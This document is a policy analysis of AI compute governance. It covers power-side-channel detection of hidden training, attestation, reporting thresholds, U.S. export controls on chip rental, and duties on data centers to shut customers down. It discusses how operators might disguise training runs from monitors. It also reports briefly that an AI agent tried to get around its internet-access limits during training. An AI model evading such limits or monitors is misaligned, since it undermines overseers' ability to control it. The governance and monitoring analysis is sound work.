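In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip to identify its workloads. With this method, the regulator would own the probe, and the operator could change the readings only by changing how the chip did its work. But inspectors would need access to the building, and probably a continuous presence there.

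Both of these studies gave the classifier examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded a chip's current while it did the work its operator had declared, and treated anything that looked different as suspicious. In a test, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It depends heavily on a clean recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor may raise constant false alarms, which would alert the regulator to the problem. Other flaws in the recording can make the monitor miss training without raising any alarm.

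Putting a probe on every chip in a large data center would take a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead looked for training in the power supply of a whole facility. Chips in training alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls at the same rate. The rate drifts when parts overheat or slow down, so the researchers used a method for tracking a changing tone in sonar recordings. A meter that takes two readings a second would be fast enough.

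| Study | Test material | Main result | Hardest disguised cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% false positives | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy on ordinary work | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | At least 99.9% of training detected; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | No operator adapted its disguise to this monitor |
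| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power data for a facility | At least 96% detected, with a 1% false-alarm rate | At least 87% detected over a full day |

These results are encouraging, but the tests were far smaller than a frontier training run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Kimpson's test model had only 168 million parameters. The facility study used no measurements from a real data center. However, Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier trained on one kind of data center chip was more than 90 percent accurate on other kinds, so a provider might not need a new classifier whenever it bought new hardware.

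Disguising a run also takes more time and compute. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small-scale tests, the most effective way of hiding from the facility meter required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. A developer that needs two or three times as many chip-hours to fool the classifier will pay much more, and the provider is more likely to notice the run from the operation count alone.

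False alarms could be a greater nuisance for honest providers. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are training runs. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, a classifier would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 other jobs, so most alarms would be false. Checking a long job repeatedly would remove random errors, but not errors caused by other work that resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues found that their detector also responded to other loads with a similar cycle. A provider should therefore ask the customer for an explanation before reporting anything.

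### Proving what the provider can't see

From outside, a provider may not be able to tell a model training on textbooks from one training on viral genomes. The provider also can't see whether the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities or how the developer plans to use it.

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. A thousand of the chips in the earlier example could perform 10^23 operations in about three days. A large provider may host many jobs of that size, and its power and traffic data would not show which used biological sequences.

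Confidential computing might let a customer prove such facts without revealing its code or data. Many modern data center chips, including the Nvidia H100, can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which keeps the contents hidden even from the operator. A developer could use one to prove the result of a safety test:

1. The developer and the regulator agree on a program that runs the test and outputs only the score.
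2. The developer loads the program and the model into the protected area.
3. The chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of what the developer has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The regulator checks the signature and confirms that the fingerprint matches the agreed program.
5. The program runs and sends the regulator the score, while the model's weights stay hidden.

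The proof that a test ran covers only the model the developer loaded. To confirm that the public is using the same model, the regulator would need a fingerprint of the weights and a way to check it against the version in service. The regulator also has to trust the chip maker, and the proof doesn't establish that the test was a good one.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could also prove whether it had used a particular dataset. Proving that it hadn't is harder, because it might have used the dataset on other chips or outside the protected area. One method they cite for verifying training data still required the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes FlexHEG, an early-stage chip design that could support negative claims by accounting for the computation done on the chip.

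### Reporting under Executive Order 14110

From October 2023 to January 2025, a U.S. executive order required AI developers to report training runs above a set computing threshold, their security measures for model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. The order used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

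Firms also had to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second if its network was faster than 100 gigabits a second. Reaching that speed takes 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example. The owner of the 20,000-chip cluster would not have had to report it, even though a customer could use it to pass 10^26 operations in 145 days. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training, but thought the reports would still help the government find the main operators.

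In September 2024, the export-control agency BIS proposed a rule that would make these reports quarterly. Companies would tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster above 10^20 operations a second, including those they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions on topics such as security and safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The proposal also narrowed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second.

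The proposal would have given BIS little outside check on American developers. An American developer renting a cluster would report its own training run, and the cloud provider would report owning the cluster, but the provider would not have to report how much the developer had used. The separate infrastructure-as-a-service proposal required that information only for foreign customers.

President Trump revoked the order before BIS issued a final rule. Because the duties came from an order rather than a statute written for AI, he could end them without asking Congress.

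### The Cloud Security Act

Congress has since considered a much narrower kind of report. The Stored Communications Act, which critics cited in opposing mandatory reports on foreign customers, also limits what providers can disclose voluntarily. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, a provider that discloses customer records to the government takes a legal risk even if it believes that a foreign adversary is exploiting its service. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) argues that this risk discourages companies from reporting such cases.

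A bill from Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs that committee, would create an exception allowing providers to report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries. Moolenaar said the bill would "require" providers to verify their users' identities, but Gottheimer's office describes the reports as voluntary, and the bill's official title mentions only exceptions for notifications.

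The two congressmen introduced the bill on June 30, 2026, and the House sent it to the Judiciary Committee. As of early July, the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) listed no further action.

The bill concerns export controls and China, so it would do little about an American developer that trained a dangerous model carelessly. It also relies on providers being willing to report paying customers. But Congress could write a similar exception for any customer above a high compute threshold, which would remove the privacy law's obstacle to safety reports.

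### What happens after a report

To influence a training run, the government needs reports well before the run ends. If reports were quarterly and covered only past activity, a developer could start a 90-day run at the beginning of a quarter and finish it before the report was due. BIS's request for six months of plans would have helped if developers disclosed their plans honestly. The infrastructure-as-a-service proposal gave providers 15 days to report, which would leave most of a long run still to come.

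Providers could report even sooner. When a customer signs a six-month lease for 20,000 chips, the provider can use the formula to estimate when the customer will pass the threshold. In the example above, reporting on the day of signing would give the regulator almost five months to respond. The provider would have to correct some of these forecasts later, since customers may run their chips less than expected or use them for something else.

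A regulator would learn most by comparing these reports with what developers have disclosed. The European Commission already requires developers to notify it of the largest models. If European cloud providers also reported large training runs, the Commission could look for runs that developers had not mentioned, ask the developers to explain them, and demand documents if the explanation was unconvincing. Heim and colleagues compare this to tax audits, in which tax authorities investigate only some returns but can examine the records behind any of them.

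The staff who read the reports would need several kinds of expertise. An export-control agency can check a chip count, but it may need outside specialists to judge whether a red-team test was thorough. The reports would also be commercially sensitive, because a rival who knew how many chips a developer had rented, and for how long, could estimate the size of the developer's next model and when it would be ready. For general policy work, such as tracking how much compute universities can get, Heim and colleagues suggest that governments use anonymous totals instead of individual reports.

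For some purposes, providers only need to keep good records, not file reports. If a model caused serious harm and nobody admitted to having trained it, investigators could ask providers which customers had used enough compute to train it. Keeping records exposes far less information about customers who have done nothing wrong than reporting does.

### Why compute thresholds age

Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude existing models and cover the next generation. But a fixed threshold can become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount required fell by half every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2026, and its developer could train it without reporting anything, even if it were dangerous. Meanwhile, as chips get faster and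 cheaper, the threshold can come to cover many models that are no longer near the frontier.

Developers now spend more compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and on letting finished models work longer on each question. Reinforcement learning may look like inference from outside because much of it consists of generating answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become too similar for classifiers to tell apart. It adds that researchers have not yet produced a comprehensive plan for governing the compute that finished models use.

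Legislators can deal with part of this through definitions, as California did by counting reinforcement learning toward its threshold. But a provider still has to recognize reinforcement learning workloads to count them.

Providers could avoid the problem by reporting any customer whose total use passes the threshold, whatever the workload. Heim and colleagues point out that a compute total is useful even without classification, and it wouldn't become less accurate when training methods changed. However, providers would also report companies that only run popular chatbots or recommend videos. Few customers use that much compute, though, and a regulator could ask them what it was for.

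Heim and colleagues also want the government to keep re-evaluating the threshold. An agency could probably do this faster than a legislature, but it isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, while the growing number of companies above it is a reason to raise it.

Another reply is to combine compute with other signs of risk. For training, Heim and colleagues suggest considering the type of data and the model's design. For a model in use, they suggest considering how many people use it, whether it can reach the internet or control physical equipment, and how far it can act without supervision. These signs would probably track danger better than compute does, but a cloud provider can see few of them, so developers would have to report most.

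An outdated threshold does less damage in a reporting rule than in a rule that bans or delays training. Some harmless customers have to file a report if the threshold is too low, and the government may not hear about a small but dangerous model if it is too high.

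## Duties attached to the chips through export licenses

A government can also put duties on data center operators through the chips they buy. The most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, and American export controls apply to them even when a factory in Taiwan makes them and a company in Norway owns them. An operator that wants the chips has to accept the conditions that come with them, wherever its data center is.

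An operator or seller may need a license to ship a chip out of the United States, to ship it from one foreign country to another, or to change its user or use within a foreign country. A change of use can require a license even years after the sale, and Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) describes the controls as applying "in perpetuity". It warns that a foreign company that only houses other firms' servers may be liable if one of its tenants or subtenants is under sanctions, although such a company sees very little of what its tenants do.

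Export licenses attach duties to chips much as the law attaches duties to untaxed fuel in a bonded terminal, where the operator may store the fuel if it keeps records and releases it only as the law allows. But the American claim on a chip lasts as long as the chip does, while the state's claim on the fuel ends once someone pays the tax. American officials also can't enter a data center in Malaysia at will, whereas the state's inspectors can visit the terminal. The officials' main leverage is that the operator will want to buy more chips.

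### Renting what one could not buy

Until November 2026, these controls covered shipping chips but not renting them out, where the customer receives the results of a computation and the chip stays in place. In January 2009 BIS, the export-control agency, said in an advisory opinion that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

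Since November 17, 2023, a seller has needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied, because exporters had lost track of which rules the agency was enforcing. So a Chinese developer could not buy 10,000 chips for its own data center in Malaysia unless the seller had a license, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company that had bought them legally.

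Chinese companies seem to have rented advanced AI chips on a large scale. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief, cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100s, which would raise its total access to advanced AI compute by about 60 percent. That implies Chinese firms had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of their own, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The rental figure comes from outside reports rather than operators' records, so it may be far off. If it is right, the rented chips could support about 11 training runs of 10^26 operations at once.

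### The data center conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control the worldwide supply of advanced chips through the AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025. The rule divided countries into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The third contained Macau and 22 countries under American arms restrictions, including China, Russia and Iran. All other countries were in the second tier, and each faced a national quota.

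The quotas were set in total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each middle-tier country could import up to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips, and could double that limit through an agreement with the U.S. government.

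A data center company could avoid applying for a license for each shipment by becoming a "validated end user". To keep that status, it had to accept a long list of conditions, which BIS published in its regulations.

| Subject | What the company had to accept |
|---|---|
| Location | No more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the first tier and 7% in any one country there; American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States |
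| Training | No training of the most advanced closed models outside the first tier, or for customers from outside it, without permission |
| Model weights | Storage on dedicated devices, with limits on how fast data could leave |
| Chip counts | A report for each facility every February 1 and August 1 |
| Security | Yearly certification by an accredited outside assessor |
| Records | Five years, open to BIS audits |
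| Penalty | Loss of status in one country or worldwide, and refusal of future chips |

The location limits in the table applied to companies with "universal" status, which let them build in many countries. A company from a middle-tier country could get national status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States.

The conditions barred windows in server rooms. They also required guards to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. The company had to review every interface through which someone might extract a controlled model's weights, and cap the rate at which data could leave through it. If someone could extract the weights within six months at that rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one that answers users' questions. Extracting one terabyte of weights in six months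 takes a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home connection.

The training condition allowed customers to fine-tune existing models if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. Running finished models remained legal, and BIS said it would restrict that abroad only if it imposed the same limits in the United States.

Smaller buyers had lighter duties. A customer outside the third tier could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license under an exception described in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a government notice to exporters. An article on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, describes certificates in which some first-tier buyers promised not to transfer computing outside the tier, including by renting it out. In early 2025, American officials were therefore already attaching rental limits to chip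 sales.

These conditions would have improved safety by making model weights harder to steal, since a thief who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. But they did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. They also exempted intentional publication, so a developer could still post online the same weights that an operator had to protect from theft.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American partners, so nobody knows how many companies would have accepted the conditions or how well BIS could have audited compliance.

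### Customer checks as a condition of selling to China

The Trump administration first set conditions on remote use when it relaxed its export policy for certain chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15 and allowed case-by-case review of applications to sell these chips to users in China and Macau. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications. The change covers the Nvidia H200 and similar or less powerful chips, up to a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, and also limits memory speed.

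The seller applies for the license, so it has to collect much of the evidence from the buyer:

1. The buyer describes how it will check its own customers and keep out prohibited ones, such as military and intelligence users and companies on American blacklists. The seller passes the description to BIS.
2. The seller lists the outside customers who will rent the chips remotely and are in, or belong to companies from, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
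3. If the buyer rents out computing, the seller verifies that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.
4. An American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale tests a sample from every shipment, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller has stated.

The seller must also show that American customers will not wait longer for chips because of the sale. Its total exports of the product to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States, measured in TPP.

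This know-your-customer duty is in force, unlike the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud providers. It is weaker than it may look because no comparable outside body tests the buyer's checks on its customers, while the outside laboratory tests only the chips, which are easy to measure. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but it may have to rely on documents from a Chinese data center that it cannot easily visit.

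The rule also left an inconsistency between buying and renting chips. A Chinese company could now apply to install H200s in Shanghai with some hope of success, but BIS would still presume refusal if the company wanted to own the same chips in Singapore. It needed no license to rent them there from another owner.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Such a rule binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments and considering changes. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

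The new section of the regulations, § 744.24, requires anyone exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced chips to get a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The 22 countries in group D:5 made up most of the third tier in 2025. Computing power counts as significant above 12 million TPP. BIS will review applications case by case.

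In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by declining to ask. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed places. This goes further than the 2024 proposal, which ignored most stakes below 25 percent, but an owner can still conceal a stake by holding it through someone else.

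Suppose a Norwegian cloud provider orders 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips, each rated at about 36,000 TPP.

- It plans to rent 500 of them to a Chinese developer. That comes to 18 million TPP, so a seller who knows of the plan needs a license before shipping.
- It plans to rent out only 300, or 10.8 million TPP. The seller doesn't need a license under this section.
- It rents the developer 300 chips at each of two sites, connected so that they share work and copy data as a single system. The rule treats these as "linked data centers" and adds them together, which gives 21.6 million TPP.
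- It starts with Norwegian customers only, and a Chinese developer asks for 500 chips a year later. The provider now has to get the license itself, although it bought the chips legally.

Morrison Foerster points out that the duty in the last case falls on whoever has the chips, even a company that took no part in the original sale. A company also cannot avoid the duty by building the chips into a larger foreign-made machine. Export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this section does not.

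A data center that was renting significant computing to covered companies before publication has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions".

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what each person sees, because it does not consider them the same threat. The exemption helps Chinese retailers and video apps, but it may be hard to police. Companies train recommender systems on the same chips as language models, and a provider may have only the customer's word for which one it is training.

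Under a separate part of the rule, sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), even if no Chinese company will use them. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files certain reports. The commerce secretary can add more countries, and BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

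For a Chinese company that wants to use American chips, the two rules of 2026 produce this result:

| What the company wants | Position from November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| To own H200-class chips in China | License needed, reviewed case by case |
| To own advanced chips in a third country | License needed; in January BIS kept its presumption of refusal |
| To rent more than 12 million TPP in a third country | License needed, reviewed case by case |
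| To rent less than that in a third country | No license under § 744.24 |
| To rent chips in the United States | Apparently no license, because nobody has exported the chips |

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

The calculation uses the speeds that chip makers advertise, leaving out the higher figures for a shortcut that skips zeros. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

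989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The H200 has more memory but the same computing speed, so the number is the same. Faster chips reach the threshold sooner.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

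At the rental price of $3 an hour assumed earlier, 759 H100s cost about $20 million a year. A mid-sized company could afford that.

Twelve million TPP is also far too little for frontier training. At 16-bit precision it equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, and at 40 percent utilization the cluster would perform about 3 × 10^17. It would need nearly 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. In 2025 the government set its license-free allowance at more than twice this level, 26.9 million TPP a year, and described such quantities as well below what the most advanced models require.

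The low threshold makes more sense if the aim is to restrict the use of models as well as their training. BIS writes that rented computing could help foreign states run models for cyberattacks, espionage and weapons development. Several hundred chips can run many copies of a trained model. A low threshold also makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rule by renting just under the limit from several unconnected providers. With a limit of 750 H100s at each, a developer would need 80 providers to gather 60,000 chips.

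It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to a provider's customers combined. BIS refers in its introduction to computing provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a total for computing provided to "companies". A provider with ten unrelated Chinese customers using 100 H100s each would be far below the limit on the first reading and over it on the second. The firm suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and how the total is calculated.

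### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026. The Senate's version, S. 3519, was in committee when IAPS analyzed it, and the Senate had apparently taken no further action by early December.

The November rule controls renting indirectly. BIS has to identify an export, a reexport or a change of use involving a physical chip, and then attach a condition about remote customers. The act would give BIS clear authority over remote access itself. This would strengthen the legal basis for rules on renting, since the agency spent years telling companies that computing services were outside its regulations. It could also allow BIS to control Chinese customers' use of chips in American data centers, because the Senate bill covers access through a cloud service whether or not a chip has moved.

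The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service, the plain rental of machines. IAPS wants to add platform services, in which the provider manages more of the system, because a developer could train the same model on them. The House text is broader and seems to cover software as a service too, which could include access to a finished AI model.

In 2026 the commerce secretary sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. IAPS found it unclear whether existing law covered people who only used the models over the internet, but Anthropic shut off access as if it did. A broad act of Congress could settle the question in the government's favor. IAPS argues that Congress could also use such an act to limit the government's licensing power.

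Neither the rule nor the act would give BIS a general power over dangerous computing. The Senate bill applies to governments, companies and people connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so it would not cover a careless developer in California or France.

### Objections to the November rule

Lawyers have questioned what the rule implies about the past. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data center projects with Chinese customers were legal. The agency's opinions from 2009 and 2014 give the companies a strong reply. Wiley concludes that before November, American export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries where the chips could not be exported. It thinks the new rule narrows that position without entirely overturning it.

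The definition of linked data centers also causes difficulty for large providers. Most big cloud companies connect their sites to move work between them, so BIS might count a company's sites on several continents as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. BIS has good reason to count linked sites together, since a provider could otherwise split one large cluster into several on paper. But the definition may reach well beyond clusters that could plausibly train one model.

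Southeast Asian companies complain that a Malaysian operator now needs a license for chips that an American competitor nearby can install without one. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), citing The Edge Malaysia, reported that shares in one contractor, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19 percent during trading on November 17. A single day's fall is weak evidence of the lasting cost, but it suggests that investors expected local firms to lose business. BIS justifies the distinction by citing the risk of diversion in the five countries. American courts can punish an American parent company, but that doesn't guarantee that its local managers will check customers more carefully.

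Governments have responded cautiously or angrily. Singapore said it was reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Some of the anger is about American law applying in other countries at all, an objection to the controls' legitimacy more than their design.

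The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule brings remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips, and that the government still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) BIS has not yet had to answer formal comments. The consistency argument is persuasive if one accepts the older controls, because it makes little sense to forbid a company to buy a machine but let it rent the same machine elsewhere.

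### Sorting customers by headquarters

These rules are useful for AI safety mainly because they establish a way to bind operators abroad. With one regulation, the United States required data centers in dozens of countries to investigate certain customers, measure what those customers rent and apply for permission above a threshold. No AI safety law has done anything comparable. By early December 2026, the rule had been in force for barely two weeks, too short a time to show whether operators will comply.

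But the rule selects customers by where they are headquartered, which is a poor guide to whether a company will lose control of a model or release one that helps people make weapons. A Chinese developer that tests its models carefully needs a license for 759 H100s, while a Canadian developer that tests nothing can rent 100,000 in Norway without one. The United States and China may still have good reasons to be rivals, and a hostile state with a powerful model is a danger in itself.

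Headquarters location is an attractive test because officials and providers can usually look it up. Only the recommender exemption depends on what the customer is building, and providers will have the most trouble knowing whether they have complied with that part of the rule. A safety test would also depend on what the customer is building, and compliance would be even harder to determine.

### What a safety condition could look like

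BIS has already written most of the pieces that a safety condition would need. A version that uses them might work as follows:

1. The condition applies to any operator abroad that receives advanced American chips, including foreign sites that belong to American companies.
2. It covers any customer, of any nationality, that uses more than about 510 million TPP, and it treats the operator's own AI division as a customer.
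3. Before providing that much computing, the operator obtains a certificate from an independent evaluator that the developer has carried out specified safety tests and protects its model weights.
4. The operator reports these customers to the government twice a year and keeps its records for five years.
5. An operator that ignores the condition loses access to new chips.

A cluster rated at 510 million TPP, or about 32,000 H100s, could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. The 510 million figure is more than 40 times the November threshold, so very few customers would reach it. The operator would only have to check that a certificate existed and was genuine, not judge anyone's safety tests.

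The evaluator would have the hard job. The January rule offers a partial precedent, since it requires testing laboratories to be independent and competent and lets BIS disqualify one at any time. But those laboratories compare a chip's speed with a number, and no equivalent number exists for a model's safety. A developer could also look for a lenient evaluator unless the government set standards and checked the results. The first certificates would have to cover a developer's procedures and earlier models, because the new model would not exist until it was trained.

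A larger weakness would be that export licenses affect only chips that leave the United States, while American developers do much of their training at home. BIS could partly address this by offering easier exports to companies that accept safety conditions for all their data centers, including American ones, though a company with no plans to operate abroad would have no reason to accept. The AI Diffusion Rule offers a precedent, since several of its conditions applied to the validated company together with its parents and subsidiaries, and some of them limited what an American company could do with its computing worldwide.

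BIS's legal authority is also in some doubt. It justifies its rules on grounds of national security and foreign policy. It could probably defend a condition aimed at models that help people build biological weapons or break into computer networks, since it already cites both dangers as reasons for the November rule. A condition about honest advertising or workers' jobs would be much harder to defend.

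BIS can make and abandon export rules quickly because the law exempts them from the usual duty to consult the public first. This exemption let BIS act within days in November and drop the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publication. An operator deciding whether to spend money on new checks would have to guess whether the next administration will still want them.

Security for model weights would be the easiest condition to revive. BIS drafted detailed requirements in 2025, and accredited assessors already certify similar standards for government cloud services. An inspector can check whether a data center meets many of the requirements without looking at a customer's code. Developers also want to protect their weights from theft, so operators would be enforcing a rule that their customers have some reason to support.

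## Duties to refuse service and shut down

An operator that breaks the American export rules may be unable to buy more chips, but that penalty doesn't stop a customer who is already using the operator's existing chips. A duty to shut down would require the operator to stop that customer. "Shutdown" can mean turning away a new customer, halting a training run, stopping a model that the public is using, or cutting off a system that is acting outside its developer's control. Each of these actions requires different evidence, and some do far more damage than others.

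### Four powers

| Power | Who would notice a problem | Who decides | What the operator does | Speed needed | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a new customer | The provider's own staff | The provider, under rules set in advance | Opens no account | Days or weeks | Nothing |
| Halt a training run | The provider, or a regulator comparing reports | A regulator | Pauses the customer's cluster | Usually days | The customer's other work there |
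| Stop a deployed model | The developer, users or victims | The developer or the government | Stops every copy it hosts | Hours or days | Every service built on the model |
| Cut off a system out of control | A victim, the developer or the operator | Whoever is on duty | Closes network connections, then stops the machines | Minutes or hours | Possibly other customers in the building |

The speeds are rough estimates of what each situation would require.

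Turning away a new customer does little harm because nobody depends on the service yet. The provider can make this decision by itself if the law gives it something simple to check, such as whether the customer is on New York's list of registered developers.

Halting a training run destroys little work as long as the operator leaves the stored data alone. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so they can restart after a hardware failure. If the latest copy is an hour old, a sudden halt wastes an hour of computing. The wait afterwards costs more. Renting 60,000 H100s at $3 an hour each costs about $4.3 million a day, so a week-long inquiry would use up about $30 million in rent. The developer could lose months of work if the operator deleted the saved copies or gave the chips to somebody else.

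A regulator usually has time to decide, because a half-trained model that nobody is using can do little. But some developers train models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, and an agent can cause trouble before its training ends. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 break-in describes an agent that tried to get around the limits on its internet access during a training run in May.

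Shutting down a deployed model requires stopping all of its copies, which run on many machines. A cloud company that sells access to the model can find the copies it runs, but a provider that only rents out chips might have to stop everything the developer runs on them, including older models and perhaps the developer's own safety monitoring.

In an emergency, the operator should usually close the network connections before cutting the power. A system with no connection can't attack other computers or copy itself to them, and the machines keep a record of what it did. Cutting the power stops the system more reliably, but it erases anything held only in memory.

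### What SB 1047 asked of operators

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have given operators a shutdown duty. It covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, the figure in President Biden's executive order, which takes about 100,000 H100s. Under *SB 1047*, an operator needed written procedures for any customer who used enough computing to train a "covered model", one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator had to:

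1. obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
2. assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
3. repeat these checks each time the customer used that much computing again;
4. record when and from which internet addresses the customer had access, and keep records of its checks for seven years;
5. be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

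These duties would have begun on January 1, 2026, according to CIO Dive. An analysis for a California Assembly committee treated the shutdown ability as part of the "know your customer" requirements, although it is a much stronger power than an identity check.

The argument for the duty was that an operator could shut down a model if its developer was unable or unwilling to do so. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as requiring both developers and those who provide their computing power to adopt safeguards against critical harms. The burden would also have fallen on very few firms. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the bill affected only firms that spent heavily on training or rented out very large clusters, and he called it the best "light-touch" bill anyone was likely to get.

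The operator section's greatest weakness was that it required an operator to be able to shut a customer down but did not specify which events called for a shutdown. The attorney general could sue over violations, and a court might then have ordered a halt, but a lawsuit is too slow for an emergency. The duty also covered all of a customer's training and running of models, so an operator that couldn't tell one workload from another could comply only by preparing to stop them all. Like the executive order, the bill would not have covered the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier.

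In his veto message, Governor Newsom warned that the bill could create a false sense of security. He also objected that smaller models could be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not discuss the duties to refuse service and shut down.

### Later proposals in Washington and London

California's SB 53 did not revive the operator duties. Two proposals from 2026 come closer.

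The first is an American bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced on July 23, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would apply to companies that offer a very expensive model to others. It would therefore cover a cloud company that sells access to such a model and earns enough from it, but not one that only rents out chips.

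The British proposal targets data centers directly. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, drafted it with the campaign group ControlAI as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, and more than ten members from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Hansard, the official record of debates, lists it among the clauses before the House of Commons on June 16 in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

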